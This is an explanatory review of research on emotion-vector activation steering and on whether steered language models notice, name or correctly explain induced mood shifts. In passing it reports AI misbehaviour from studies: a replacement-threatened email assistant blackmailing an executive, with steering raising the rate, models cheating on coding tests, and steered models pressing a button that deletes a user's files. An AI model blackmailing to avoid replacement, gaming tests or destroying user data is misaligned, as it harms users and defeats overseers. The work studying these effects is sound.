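# Misattributed causes of mood shifts induced by activation steering in language models

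## Steering a model's mood and asking it for the cause

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by adding a chosen vector to the numbers the model computes as it runs, without changing the text it reads. Some of these vectors correspond to emotions, and adding one mid-conversation can make the model's replies gloomier, angrier or more cheerful. A user who notices the shift may ask the model what caused it. The true cause is the added vector, which appears nowhere in the conversation, so an answer that attributes the shift to something the user said is a misattribution.

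Steering lets experimenters check a model's explanation for a gloomy reply, because they know which vector they added, at which point, and how large it was. Outside the laboratory, nobody has an independent record of the cause, so there is little to check the explanation against.

### Where the vector goes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it holds a list of several thousand numbers, which it passes through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model often used in this literature, has 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. Layers also contain attention, which lets the computation at one token use what the model computed at earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the latest token into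 probabilities for the next token, picks one, and repeats the process on the longer text.

Because every layer adds to the same running total, an experimenter can add to it too. The steering code catches the numbers as they leave a layer, changes them and passes them on:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at one token after one layer, v is the steering vector, and α is a number that sets the steering strength. The next layer receives the sum as a single list of numbers, with nothing to mark which part came from v. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) describes the operation more generally as a function that takes a hidden state and an emotional setting and returns an altered hidden state. The setting's three coordinates are valence (how pleasant the emotion is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance (how much in control one feels).

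The value of α means little by itself. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) compared coefficients of 5, 10 and 50 in three models, on 80 scenarios per emotion, and found that the emotional tone of the replies grew with the coefficient. But a coefficient of 10 can be a shove in one model and a nudge in another, since models differ in how large their residual streams are. A more useful figure is the relative strength:

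ρ = ‖αv‖ / (mean ‖h‖)

The double bars denote a vector's length, or norm, and the mean is taken over many tokens at the given layer. Suppose v has length 2 and α is 10, so the added vector has length 20. Then ρ is 0.5 if the residual stream at that layer has an average length of 40, but only 0.05 if the average is 400. When v is perpendicular to h, a ρ of 0.5 rotates the residual stream by about 27 degrees, and a ρ of 0.05 rotates it by about 3.

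Even ρ does not make two studies fully comparable. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added vectors after a single layer, at strengths from 0.3 to 1.5. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) used much smaller strengths, from 0.005 to 0.05, but added the vector at every layer, so the effects could accumulate. The number of tokens that receive the vector also matters.

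### How to build an emotion vector

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of where such vectors come from. The researchers work at the AI company Anthropic and studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They began with 171 emotion words, among them "happy", "desperate" and "brooding", and 100 story premises, such as a neighbor who wants to install a fence. For each combination of emotion and premise, Claude wrote 12 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, which made 1,200 stories per emotion and roughly 205,000 in total. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behavior, dialogue, bodily sensations and circumstance.

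The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream. Within each story they averaged over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Averaging again over all the stories for one emotion e gives a mean activation, m(e). Most of what m(e) contains has nothing to do with e, because all the stories share a language, a format and a cast of troubled characters. So they subtracted the average over all the emotions:

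v(e) = m(e) − (mean of m over all 171 emotions)

The researchers cleaned the emotion vectors as a last step, because they had found that things unrelated to emotion could sometimes move the model's activations along them. They ran a set of emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and computed the principal components of the activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. They kept enough components to account for half the variance and projected them out of each emotion vector. Projecting a unit vector u out of v replaces v with v − (v·u)u, which has no component along u. Their qualitative findings still held without this step.

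Other groups also use a difference of averages but vary the details. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, subtracted the average for passages about negative states, such as dread and weariness, from the average for passages about positive ones, such as relief and serenity. This gave them a single vector for good versus bad. Ferrara used a pain vector, made by contrasting sentences about pain with matched sentences about other things.

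Decent evidence suggests that the vectors respond to meaning and not just to vocabulary. When Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, and varied only the dose, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose toward dangerous levels. It is disputed whether such a vector represents a state of the model itself or only an emotion that the text is about.

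### What steering does to behavior

To test whether the emotion vectors affect Claude's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of activities drawn from a list of 64, which ranged from explaining science in simple terms to helping with fraud. From these choices they computed an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each activity. They then repeated this with an emotion vector added at strength 0.5 to the tokens that named half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the conventional Elo scale, an activity that was evenly matched with another would win about 77% of their pairings after gaining 212 points, and about 15% after losing 303.

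These are large effects, but 0.5 is a high steering strength. The model was asked to describe defrauding elderly people while "blissful" was active on those words. At strength 0.3, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote about making someone's day brighter and didn't mention the fraud. Some of the change in preference may therefore occur because the model no longer registers what the option is.

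Much weaker steering can also change behavior if it is sustained. In one test scenario, an AI email assistant learns that it faces replacement and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Steering with the "desperate" vector throughout, at a strength of 0.05, raised the rate to 72%, while steering with the "calm" vector at the same strength lowered it to zero.

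Steering can also change a model's conduct without changing its tone. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the same research, describes coding tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. Steering with "desperate" made it cheat more often, sometimes with no visible emotion in its writing. A user reading such a transcript would see no shift in tone to ask about.

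When steering shifts a model's tone, both people and software can detect the change. Jeong steered nine small open models and gave the output to an independent emotion classifier, which found the expected shift in 37 of 40 cases. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who did not know the condition agreed unanimously that steering between joy and anger had moved the text the intended way. The joyful text stayed fluent, but the angry text became garbled profanity. The usable range of steering strengths differs by emotion and by model, and above it the replies are too incoherent for anyone to explain their tone.

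### What "mood" can mean here

Human moods last, so someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a similarly lasting state in Claude and did not find one. Their emotion vectors were local, meaning that the activity at a given token reflects the emotion relevant to the words coming next, whether that emotion belongs to the assistant, the user or a fictional character.

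They also looked for a lasting state directly by training a classifier on dialogues in which a character has an emotion but may be hiding it or talking about something else. On held-out dialogues, it picked the right emotion out of fifteen between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little discernible emotion, and the researchers suspected it had learned quirks of its training data. They do not rule out a lasting state in a form their methods miss.

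In this setting, an induced mood is a vector that the experimenter adds across many tokens, often for a whole reply or conversation, and the mood lasts because the experimenter keeps adding the vector.

Some of the effect can continue after steering stops. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering only the beginning of a reply, sometimes a single token, often keeps much of the effect of steering the whole reply. It offers two possible explanations. The first steered words may set a direction that the model continues from its own text, or a hidden state may persist. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that a probe could still read a user's original emotion from a model's hidden states well into a long reply, with anger and fear fading most slowly. This is weaker evidence for a persistent state than it looks, because the user's message is still in the context and the model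 can attend to it at every token.

Berg and Kaiser separated the effect of steering from the effect of the text a model writes while steered. Their models "visited" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7, and wrote a few sentences about each. In the best-controlled version of the experiment, the models wrote everything without steering. The researchers then had each model reprocess the finished text and added the good-versus-bad vector only during the passages about one zone. They then switched off the vector and asked which zone the model would continue in. The visible text was identical in every condition, and the only difference was in the key-value cache, which stores the intermediate results from earlier tokens that attention uses. In five of seven open models, this difference reliably moved the choice toward the positively steered zone and away from the negatively steered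 one.

So a steering vector can leave a trace that no reader could find in the transcript. The trace is more like a good or bad reputation for the zone than a mood that the visitor carried out of it. In all three models tested this way, the effect on the model's own choice was about the same size when the passages described a visit by a person named Maya instead of the model.

### Three questions to put to a steered model

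In a hypothetical exchange, a user is working with a model on a packing list for a week in Lisbon and has mentioned going alone. From the third reply onward, a researcher adds a "gloomy" vector. The model keeps listing items, but now writes that one towel will do, since nobody will be waiting at the beach. The user asks why its replies have become so bleak. "You said you were going alone," the model answers, "and I suppose that stayed with me." It could just as easily have cited the task ("packing lists get dreary after a while") or its own temperament ("I've always leaned toward the melancholy"). All three explanations sound plausible, but none mentions the vector.

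Experiments need to separate three parts of the user's question: whether anything changed, what changed, and why. A model that says something changed has detected the change, and one that correctly names gloom has identified it. Any cause the model gives is its attribution.

A model can succeed at one of detecting a mood shift, identifying the new mood and attributing it to a cause, yet fail at another. In the Lisbon case, the user has already said that the tone changed and what it changed to, so the model can give a cause without having detected anything. Even without being told, it could reread its line about the towel and conclude that it sounds gloomy, as any other reader would. A model can also detect and identify the shift perfectly and still attribute it to the wrong cause.

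Most experiments don't ask the model why its mood changed. Ferrara steered models while they worked through neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed and had them choose among pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing. The models rarely reported the emotion they had been steered toward, and they weren't asked for a cause. Sofroniew and colleagues came a little closer when they steered Claude with twelve different emotions and asked, "What just happened?" The sampled replies all said that Claude lacked the context to answer, which was reasonable because the question opened the conversation and there was no earlier tone to compare with the new one. No published study appears to have counted the answers models give when asked why their tone changed.

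### When a stated cause is wrong

Rerunning the same conversation with α set to zero can show whether a model has misattributed a mood shift. If the tone does not change in the rerun, the conversation alone was not enough to change it, and the vector made the difference. A model that attributed the shift to the conversation was therefore wrong. Attributing it to the task or to temperament would also be wrong, because both were the same in the two runs.

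The remark about going alone may still have played a part, if the vector needs sad content in the prompt to have its effect. A further run with the vector but without the remark can settle this. If the towel line is just as bleak, the remark contributed nothing. If the bleakness goes away, the model's answer was incomplete rather than wrong.

Models also pick their words partly at random, so a single pair of runs proves little, and the comparison has to be between rates. About 72 of 100 runs with the "desperate" vector end in blackmail, against 22 of 100 without it. At least 50 of those 72 runs, or about 69%, would therefore not have ended in blackmail without the vector. We can't tell from the rates whether the rest would have, so a model that blamed the threat of replacement in one of those runs might be right.

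Once steering has produced a gloomy sentence, that sentence becomes part of the text and can make later sentences gloomy too. If the experimenter removes the vector but keeps the model's steered sentences, some of the gloom may survive. In Berg and Kaiser's setting, when a model reprocessed its steered descriptions without the vector, the words alone still shifted its choice of zone. To test the vector's whole effect, the experimenter has to go back to the point where the vector was first applied, keep the user's messages unchanged, and let the model write its replies again without the vector. A model that says it turned bleak because its last few sentences were bleak may have named a real intermediate cause, even though it has missed the original one.

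## What models report while an emotion vector is active

The closest published test of whether a steered model can report its own mood is Ferrara's. The models nearly always answered that nothing had changed, even though pain, sadness and fear vectors had altered their writing and a simple classifier could identify the active vector from their activations.

### The vectors and the question

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) derived a vector for pain, as distinct from unpleasantness in general, by contrasting sentences about painful situations, such as injury, grief, humiliation and repeated failure, with sentences about fear, disgust, harmless bodily sensations and other controls. The researchers then added the vector to 25 open models as they completed bland sentences ending in "I feel:". All 25 changed in much the same way as the steering grew stronger. At a low strength,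 a model that had just read about a drawer might write that it was trapped in the drawer. Stronger steering produced declarations of failure and worthlessness, and even stronger steering produced repetition or nonsense.

This pain is closer to shame than to physical pain. When Ferrara steered Llama-3.1-8B at ρ = 0.6, roughly the strength that Tagliabue and colleagues used, 9 of 10 completions contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless". None of the 160 completions in that check mentioned physical pain. A model that called the resulting state sadness would be close to correct, but the scoring would count its answer as a failure to identify pain.

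Ferrara tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. Chat models often deny having feelings by default, which could mask a report of emotion. Ferrara therefore also ran the two Qwen models with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that Tagliabue and colleagues had trained to remove the denial. In Tagliabue and colleagues' tests, the 32B model denied having feelings in all eight replies before this training and in none afterward.

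Each of these five configurations ran on 120 neutral tasks with a vector added after one layer, at a ρ of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 or 1.5. The vector was added at every token of the task and of the model's answer. Every vector changed the answer in at least 79% of tasks at every strength. In a new turn, the model was then asked to report whether anything had changed and to pick the best description from pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. One version of the question was framed as a research check, another mentioned that a researcher might have injected a pattern of activity, and a third just asked how the model felt.

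In all three versions, the model was asked what had changed, not what had caused the change, and could answer "nothing". In two of them, it was also told that nothing had happened on some trials. The Lisbon user's question presupposed a change, which can draw a different kind of answer. These experiments measure detection and identification, so they can't show how often a model would blame the conversation, the task or its own temperament.

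### What the controls rule out

A model can give the right answer simply because it gives the same answer on nearly every trial. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, an earlier paper that set out most of the controls, Ferrara (2026) asked models whether anyone had altered their computation. Mistral-7B said yes on 95% of the trials with an alteration, but also on 90% of the sham runs, which follow the same procedure but leave the model alone. Qwen2.5-7B said no every time. A model's answers count as detection only if they differ from its answers on sham runs.

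Random vectors deal with a subtler problem. An emotion vector disrupts the model's output, and a model might notice the disruption without registering any emotion. A random vector of the same length makes a poor comparison, because it usually disrupts the output less. Ferrara therefore matched the random vectors to the pain vector by their effect, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = ½(p + q)

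Here p and q are the model's next-token probabilities with and without the vector, m is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. JS is zero when the vector doesn't change the probabilities. For each model and strength, three random vectors came within 3% of the pain vector's average divergence. The sadness and fear vectors matched the pain vector only in length.

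The model might also infer its mood from its own words. To separate the effect of the words from that of the hidden state, Ferrara had the model process each finished transcript twice, once with the vector re-applied to the task and the answer, and once without the vector as a text-only control. In both versions, the vector was off during the question and report that followed. Since the transcripts were identical, any systematic difference between the two reports must come from traces the vector left in the activations.

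### Asking after the vector is off

The 52,920 reports from the three smaller configurations, the 7B and 8B models, contain almost no sign of the injected emotions. Each configuration produced 17,640 reports, 49 for each combination of task and wording. These were two reports for each of six vectors (three emotional, three random) at each of four strengths, plus one from a sham run.

Ferrara sorted the emotion trials into 108 groups of 120, one for each combination of configuration, wording, emotion and strength. In 106 of the groups, there was no trial in which the model named the emotion with the vector re-applied but not from the text alone. If such trials occurred at a true rate of p, the chance of seeing none in 120 would be (1 − p)¹²⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 2.5%. So in those groups, re-applying the vector probably raised the rate at which the model named the emotion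 by less than 2.5 percentage points over the text alone. The other two groups had one such trial each, so their limit is 3.9 points.

Llama came closest to an exception. At ρ = 1.5, under the wording about an injected pattern, it named pain in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 from the text alone. In the same group, it signaled some change in 8 trials where the text-only control did not, and the reverse never happened. Llama may have detected something there without identifying it, but with this many groups, an isolated result could easily be chance.

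The 32B model's answers hardly varied. Without the adapter, all 17,640 of its reports said that nothing had changed. Across runs with and without the adapter, it never named pain in 2,880 trials with the pain vector. Such constant answers are hard to interpret, because the model may have a trained habit of saying "nothing" that would override any signal. The adapter was meant to get around this habit, but it mostly replaced it with another. Under the injected-pattern wording, Qwen2.5-7B with its adapter reported an unemotional pattern at least 90% of the time, whether the run used an emotion vector, a random vector or no vector.

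Models also fail to report alterations with no emotional content. In the earlier framework paper, Ferrara intervened on eight models from seven developers, for instance by zeroing or replacing some of their activations, and scored their reports by AUROC, the probability that a report from an altered run points more strongly toward "something changed" than the report from a sham run. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of runs the AUROC was 0.5007, and a statistical test put the advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. Those pairs came from only two of the models. The comparison of all eight also came out at chance, but it was much less precise because it had only 508 usable pairs.

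In that study, Qwen2.5-7B always reported that nothing had changed, but its average stated confidence was 0.86 in sham runs and 0.62 when its computation had been altered. Its confidence separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647, which is too weak to show whether the model was altered in any single conversation. But the result means that a model can report no change even when another part of the same reply differs between altered and sham runs.

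### Asking while the vector is on

In the main runs, the model was steered only before the question, so it read the question and wrote its report without the vector. This is a fair objection to those runs, so Ferrara repeated the test at two strengths with the vector on throughout.

With the pain vector active at a steering strength of ρ = 0.6, Llama answered "nothing changed" 93.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 78.1% and Qwen2.5-32B 100%. Only Qwen2.5-7B with its adapter ever named pain at this strength, in 1.9% of reports.

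At ρ = 1.5 the models often stopped answering the question. When asked how it felt, Qwen2.5-7B wrote "I am so damned worthless, alone" and continued similarly. Between 65% and 100% of the reports contained no usable choice from the list, so Ferrara had a model from the other family classify them without telling it which vector had been active.

The vector might produce prose like this in response to any question, even though it reads like a report of misery. To check, Ferrara kept the vector on and asked the same models about the emotional tone of a neutral passage attributed to another person. The steered Qwen2.5-7B again wrote about being alone and worthless, although the passage was about a kitchen table. Self-reports can count as more than a bias toward gloomy words only if they name the emotion more often than the answers about neutral passages do.

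In another control, an unsteered copy of the model read the steered answer, again presented as someone else's, and judged its tone. This measures how much of the mood an outside reader can detect from the words. The table gives the results for the pain vector as percentages of trials.

| Configuration | Names pain in itself, ρ = 0.6 | Names pain in itself, ρ = 1.5 | Names pain in a neutral passage, ρ = 1.5 | Unsteered reader finds pain, ρ = 1.5 | Unsteered reader finds sadness, ρ = 1.5 |
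|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 37.8 | 38.3 | 24.2 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B + adapter | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 79.2 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B + adapter | 0.0 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 53.3 |

The steered Llama reported pain in itself 37.8% of the time, but it reported pain in the neutral passage just as often, so the 37.8% is not evidence of self-knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B with its adapter is the only configuration that reported pain in itself more often than in the passage, by 2.2 points.

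The unsteered reader identified mood far better than the models did when judging themselves. In the four Qwen configurations, it identified either pain or sadness in 68% to 98% of the pain-steered answers. But unsteered models with the same kind of text in their context named pain in only 5 of 1,800 trials when asked about their own state. These models mostly failed to infer their mood from their own words, partly because the research check instructed them to attend to their internal state and "not to the content of the task or your answer".

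Sadness and fear showed up more in the models' reports than pain did. In 6 of 20 combinations of configuration, emotion and strength, the steered model reported the injected emotion more often in itself than in the neutral passage. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, reported fear in itself in 37.2% of trials at ρ = 1.5 and in the passage in 7.5%. Qwen2.5-32B reported sadness in itself in 43.9% and in the passage in 28.3%. In two other combinations, both for sadness, the model reported the emotion more often in the passage.

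The six positive results are not clear evidence of self-access. The self-reports followed a steered answer, and an unsteered reader recognized fear in 62% to 78% of the fear-steered answers at ρ = 1.5. The comparison passage was neutral, so some of the gap may come from the fearful language in the model's own answers.

### Other questions, other results

A model that can answer "nothing" can avoid naming a state, so Ferrara also had the model choose between two labels, such as pain and sadness. In other formats, the model either described its state freely, with permission to say that it noticed nothing unusual, or finished the sentence "Right now I feel". These runs used the 7B and 8B models and added vectors for joy, anger and calm, as well as for the ocean, bread and music.

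When the choice was forced, re-applying the vector did not shift answers toward pain for any pair of options, compared with the text alone. Llama chose the right topic in 88% to 97% of trials at the higher strengths, but it scored just as well from the text alone, because its steered answers mentioned bread or the ocean.

For joy, however, Llama at ρ = 1.5 chose joy over sadness in 86% of trials with the joy vector re-applied and in 60% from the text alone. When Qwen2.5-7B with its adapter finished the sentence about how it felt, it named fear in 24% of trials with the fear vector and in none from the text alone. So the hidden state can sometimes tip a report toward the right emotion, but it usually didn't. Of the 162 comparisons of two-way choices, 6 moved reliably toward the injected label and 20 moved away from it.

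Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), again including Ferrara, had reported much better results with the same Llama model in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*. They asked it to select its current emotional state from a shuffled list. With vectors added at layers 16 and 17, its choice matched the injected emotion in up to 98.6% of cases. The vector was active while the model chose, so it could have pushed the model directly toward an emotional word. The neutral-passage control is meant to catch this effect. Without such a control, a high match rate doesn't establish that the model was reporting its state.

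Even so, leakage doesn't explain why Llama picked the matching emotion almost every time in one study and said "nothing" almost every time in the other. The studies used different emotions, took their vectors from different source texts, and measured steering strength on different scales. One study asked for an emotion, while two of Ferrara's three wordings asked about a change. The studies differ in too many ways to say which difference matters.

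The layer where the vector is added may affect whether a model reports the intended emotion. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also added vectors at every layer, and in one such setting 92% of the model's open-ended writing expressed the intended emotion, but only 34% of its multiple-choice self-reports did. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) steered Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time and had them choose among six emotions and "neutral". At the most favorable strength, happiness ranked first when the vector was added at 29 of 88 layers, while fear ranked first at no more than 7 layers at any strength.

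An experiment at one layer could therefore miss a report that steering at another would produce. Ferrara also checked an early and a late layer. Injecting at layer 8 did shift two-way choices toward sadness, joy and the ocean in both models tested, and Llama chose sadness over fear in 18 more trials per hundred. A vector added that early may still act much like the word it came from. Choices did not shift toward pain at any of the layers.

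### What a classifier and a trained model can read

Ferrara tested whether the vector's effect had faded by the time the models answered, which would explain their silence. The test used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. The probe was applied to the last token before the report, on tasks not used in its training. With the vector re-applied to the earlier text, it distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. On the text-only transcripts, its accuracy was 58% to 77%, so the words alone do not explain its success.

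The information also lasts to the final layer, just before the model chooses its next token, where a probe could still sort seven conditions with 99.5% accuracy in Llama and 84% in Qwen2.5-7B. The probe's success doesn't show that the model itself uses the information. It also leaves open whether the model has access to states that a probe can decode but the model doesn't report.

The vector also may not represent anything that the model ought to report. If it only marked a text as being about pain, a model could truthfully say that it felt nothing. Tagliabue and colleagues found that conversations in which a user mistreats the model activate the pain direction, while those in which the user is suffering do not. Ferrara's results were more mixed. Sentences about "my" pain moved activations about twice as far along the direction as matched sentences about someone else's. But when the same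 insults targeted the assistant, a coworker or the user, activation was clearly highest for the assistant at only 3 of 32 layers in Llama and 15 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B. In the late layers, harm to other people produced stronger activation. So the vector carries some information about whose pain a text describes, but this evidence falls far short of establishing that the pain is the model's own.

Training can make the models report these states. Ferrara trained a new adapter on transcripts of 80 tasks, in which the model's answer was always the one it gave without steering. The text was therefore identical in every condition, and the model could identify the vector only from its activations. On 40 new tasks, the trained Llama and Qwen2.5-7B models gave the correct report every time, even when the question was worded in a way they had not seen in training. Without this training, the same models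 named pain, sadness or fear in 0% of trials on the same transcripts.

This shows that a correct report is possible and that the test would have detected one. But training may have built a new connection between the activations and the answer, so the result doesn't show that the untrained models have an unused ability. The adapters' performance on unfamiliar emotions suggests that the connection is narrow. In a second experiment, Ferrara trained them on six directions, including pain, fear and joy, and tested them on five others. Both models still identified all the trained directions correctly. When the question was worded as in training, Llama never named a new direction correctly, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in at most 6% of trials.

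A Qwen2.5-7B model trained to report its states reported sadness as pain in every trial and anger as fear in 70% of trials, while it reported calm as nothing. Of the directions it was trained on, pain was the closest to sadness and fear was the closest to anger. So a model trained this way can confidently report the nearest label it has learned, even when that label is wrong.

### Changed choices without a changed report

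Vectors that models don't report can still seriously affect what they do. Tagliabue and colleagues gave steered models a choice between a button that might permanently delete the user's poems and photos of their children, and one that turned on a desk lamp. Without steering, the 32B model with its adapter never chose the button that might delete the files. It chose that button 83% of the time with the pain vector and 10% of the time with a sadness vector of the same length. Ferrara reran this comparison on the same configuration and got 83% and 16%.

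Tagliabue and colleagues asked the steered model which button would be better to press and which would be worse. On 52% of prompts, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions. The vector seems to make the model more likely to pick the harmful button whichever question it is asked, so picking it does not mean that the model wanted to cause harm.

Ferrara asked the model about its state after a related version of the task. One button was described as relieving the model's pain but would delete all the user's files, and the other did nothing. Qwen2.5-32B without its adapter never pressed the harmful button in sham runs, but pressed it in 38% of trials with the pain vector. The vector was re-applied for the reports that followed. Across this and two similar pairs of buttons, the model named pain in none of its 1,212 reports and never reported a change.

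After pressing a harmful button, Qwen2.5-7B named pain less often with the vector re-applied (6% of trials) than when it read the transcript without the vector (15%). The transcript mentioned pain when describing the buttons, which probably accounts for many of the answers that named pain without the vector.

The harmful choices also depended on the order of the buttons, which was visible in the prompt. With the pain vector active, Qwen2.5-32B pressed the button that deleted the files in 67% of trials when the prompt described that button first, and in 9% when it came second. A complete explanation of the choice would have to mention both the vector and the order. Ferrara asked the model only what had changed in its state, so there is no record of how it would have explained pressing the button.

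## Noticing a change without knowing what changed

Some models larger than those in the emotion tests detect when a researcher has altered their activations, but often can't identify what the researcher added. Most of the evidence comes from vectors for ordinary concepts, such as bread or secrecy, rather than moods.

### Lindsey's injected thoughts

The basic design comes from Lindsey's study of nine Claude models, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. "Sadness" was one of the 50 words used in the main tests, but a vector made this way may capture a readiness to talk about sadness, which would not necessarily make a reply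 sound sad.

Each trial opened with a message from an interpretability researcher, who told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. Lindsey supplied the model's reply, "Ok.", and then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The steering began just before this question and continued while the model answered.

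To succeed, the model had to say yes, name the right concept and stay coherent. Its claim to notice the thought also had to come before any mention of the concept. This order was required because steered models tend to start talking about whatever the vector represents, so a model could infer what had happened from its own half-finished sentence. Lindsey doesn't count this as introspection, because anyone else reading the sentence could draw the same conclusion.

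Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 sham runs, so their actual false-alarm rate is probably below 3%.

To test whether the vectors made models say yes to everything, Lindsey asked 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The vectors did not produce more yes answers. A vector for bread might also make a model claim to detect a thought because doing so lets it mention bread. Lindsey therefore tried a version in which a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still detected the thought in 18% of 50 trials.

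In most trials, though, the model failed. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied in one reply that there was any injected thought. But the vector visibly affected that reply, which added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

Lindsey's impression was that Opus 4.1 did best with abstract concepts, especially ones with some emotional charge. In a few successful trials, the model also described an emotional reaction to the injection. Lindsey warns that anything the model says beyond noticing the injection and naming the concept may be confabulated, including these reactions. Correctly naming a concept therefore gives us no reason to trust the model's description of how the injection felt.

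### Asking without a warning

In Lindsey's prompt, the researcher tells the model that someone may be interfering, who that is and how they do it. A model that answers yes is accepting a cause the researcher has already suggested. The user in the Lisbon conversation gives no such hint.

Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the setup. It said yes in 20% of trials without a vector and in 42% of 50 trials with one, so it might have given nearly half of the latter yes answers without the vector. Only two of the 50 replies suggested introspection. With the "amphitheaters" vector, the model described concert halls made of "pure cognitive structure", and with "memories", it mentioned different textures of remembering. The model doesn't attribute the experience to an outside intervention in either reply as Lindsey quotes it.

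Open models also do worse without the explanation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares several versions of the prompt on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. Both models detected fewer injections and gave more false alarms when asked just "Notice anything unusual?" than with the standard prompt.

### Why so many apples?

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the layer where each did best, Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9% of trials and Llama in 31.7%, excluding garbled and off-topic replies. Correct identification of the concept peaked at only 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. Neither model gave a false alarm, but with just 30 sham runs for Qwen and 50 for Llama, their true false-alarm rates could be as high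 as about 10% and 6%.

Qwen detected a thought but named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%.

It isn't clear why the models so often guess "apple" when they misidentify an injected concept. Without steering, Qwen gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked to name a word, which suggests that it treats "apple" as a typical word. But the probability falls to 2.4% when it is asked for a random word. Llama gives "apple" only a 0.01% probability when asked to name a word, yet "apple" is still its most common wrong guess about an injection.

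Excluding apples, Qwen's wrong guesses were also more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. They averaged 4.06 on a five-point scale of concreteness, compared with 3.70 for the injected concepts, and 6.59 on a nine-point scale of pleasantness, compared with 5.79. The models' wrong guesses also tended to be calm rather than exciting. If emotion vectors have the same effect, a model steered toward gloom could notice a change but guess that it was something pleasant. The 821 concepts include grief, misery and happiness, but Lederman and Mahowald don't report separate results for them.

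They conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the model detects a change but can't identify it, and that when it names the right concept, it does so because the vector is pushing it to talk about that concept. The wrong guesses are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The grading instructions counted any guess close in meaning to the injected concept as correct, so the guesses marked wrong were bound to look unrelated to it. The concentration of guesses on a single word is better evidence, because the grading would not produce it.

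### Changing one without the other

If noticing and naming depend on different processes, it should be possible to change one without affecting the other much. Lederman and Mahowald first tried this by "priming" the model, replacing its opening "Ok." with the concept, such as "Bread." In Qwen, this raised correct identification from 6.1% to 23.8% at the layer where priming helped most. Detection rose less, from 22.7% to 34.1% at its most responsive layer. Llama showed the same pattern with smaller gains.

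A model predictably names bread more often when the word is already in the conversation. The sham runs, which had no vector, are more informative because neither model claimed to detect a thought in them, even with the out-of-place word in its own earlier turn. So the models weren't reporting a thought just because their transcript looked odd.

In the next experiment, they steered Qwen while it read the prompt but stopped before it began to answer. Qwen detected the injection about as often as before, but with vectors added at layers 50 to 90, it mentioned the concept much less. This fits the idea that Qwen names the concept correctly because the steering continues while it answers. However, mentions did not clearly drop at layers 20 to 40, which include the layers where other controls make Qwen's detection most credible.

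The timing within replies supports the same conclusion. Qwen often answered yes or no in its first token. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, while correct ones took about 15 words when the vector was added at layer 20 and about 43 when it was added at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model quickly gives a default guess unless the steering is strong enough to move it toward the right word.

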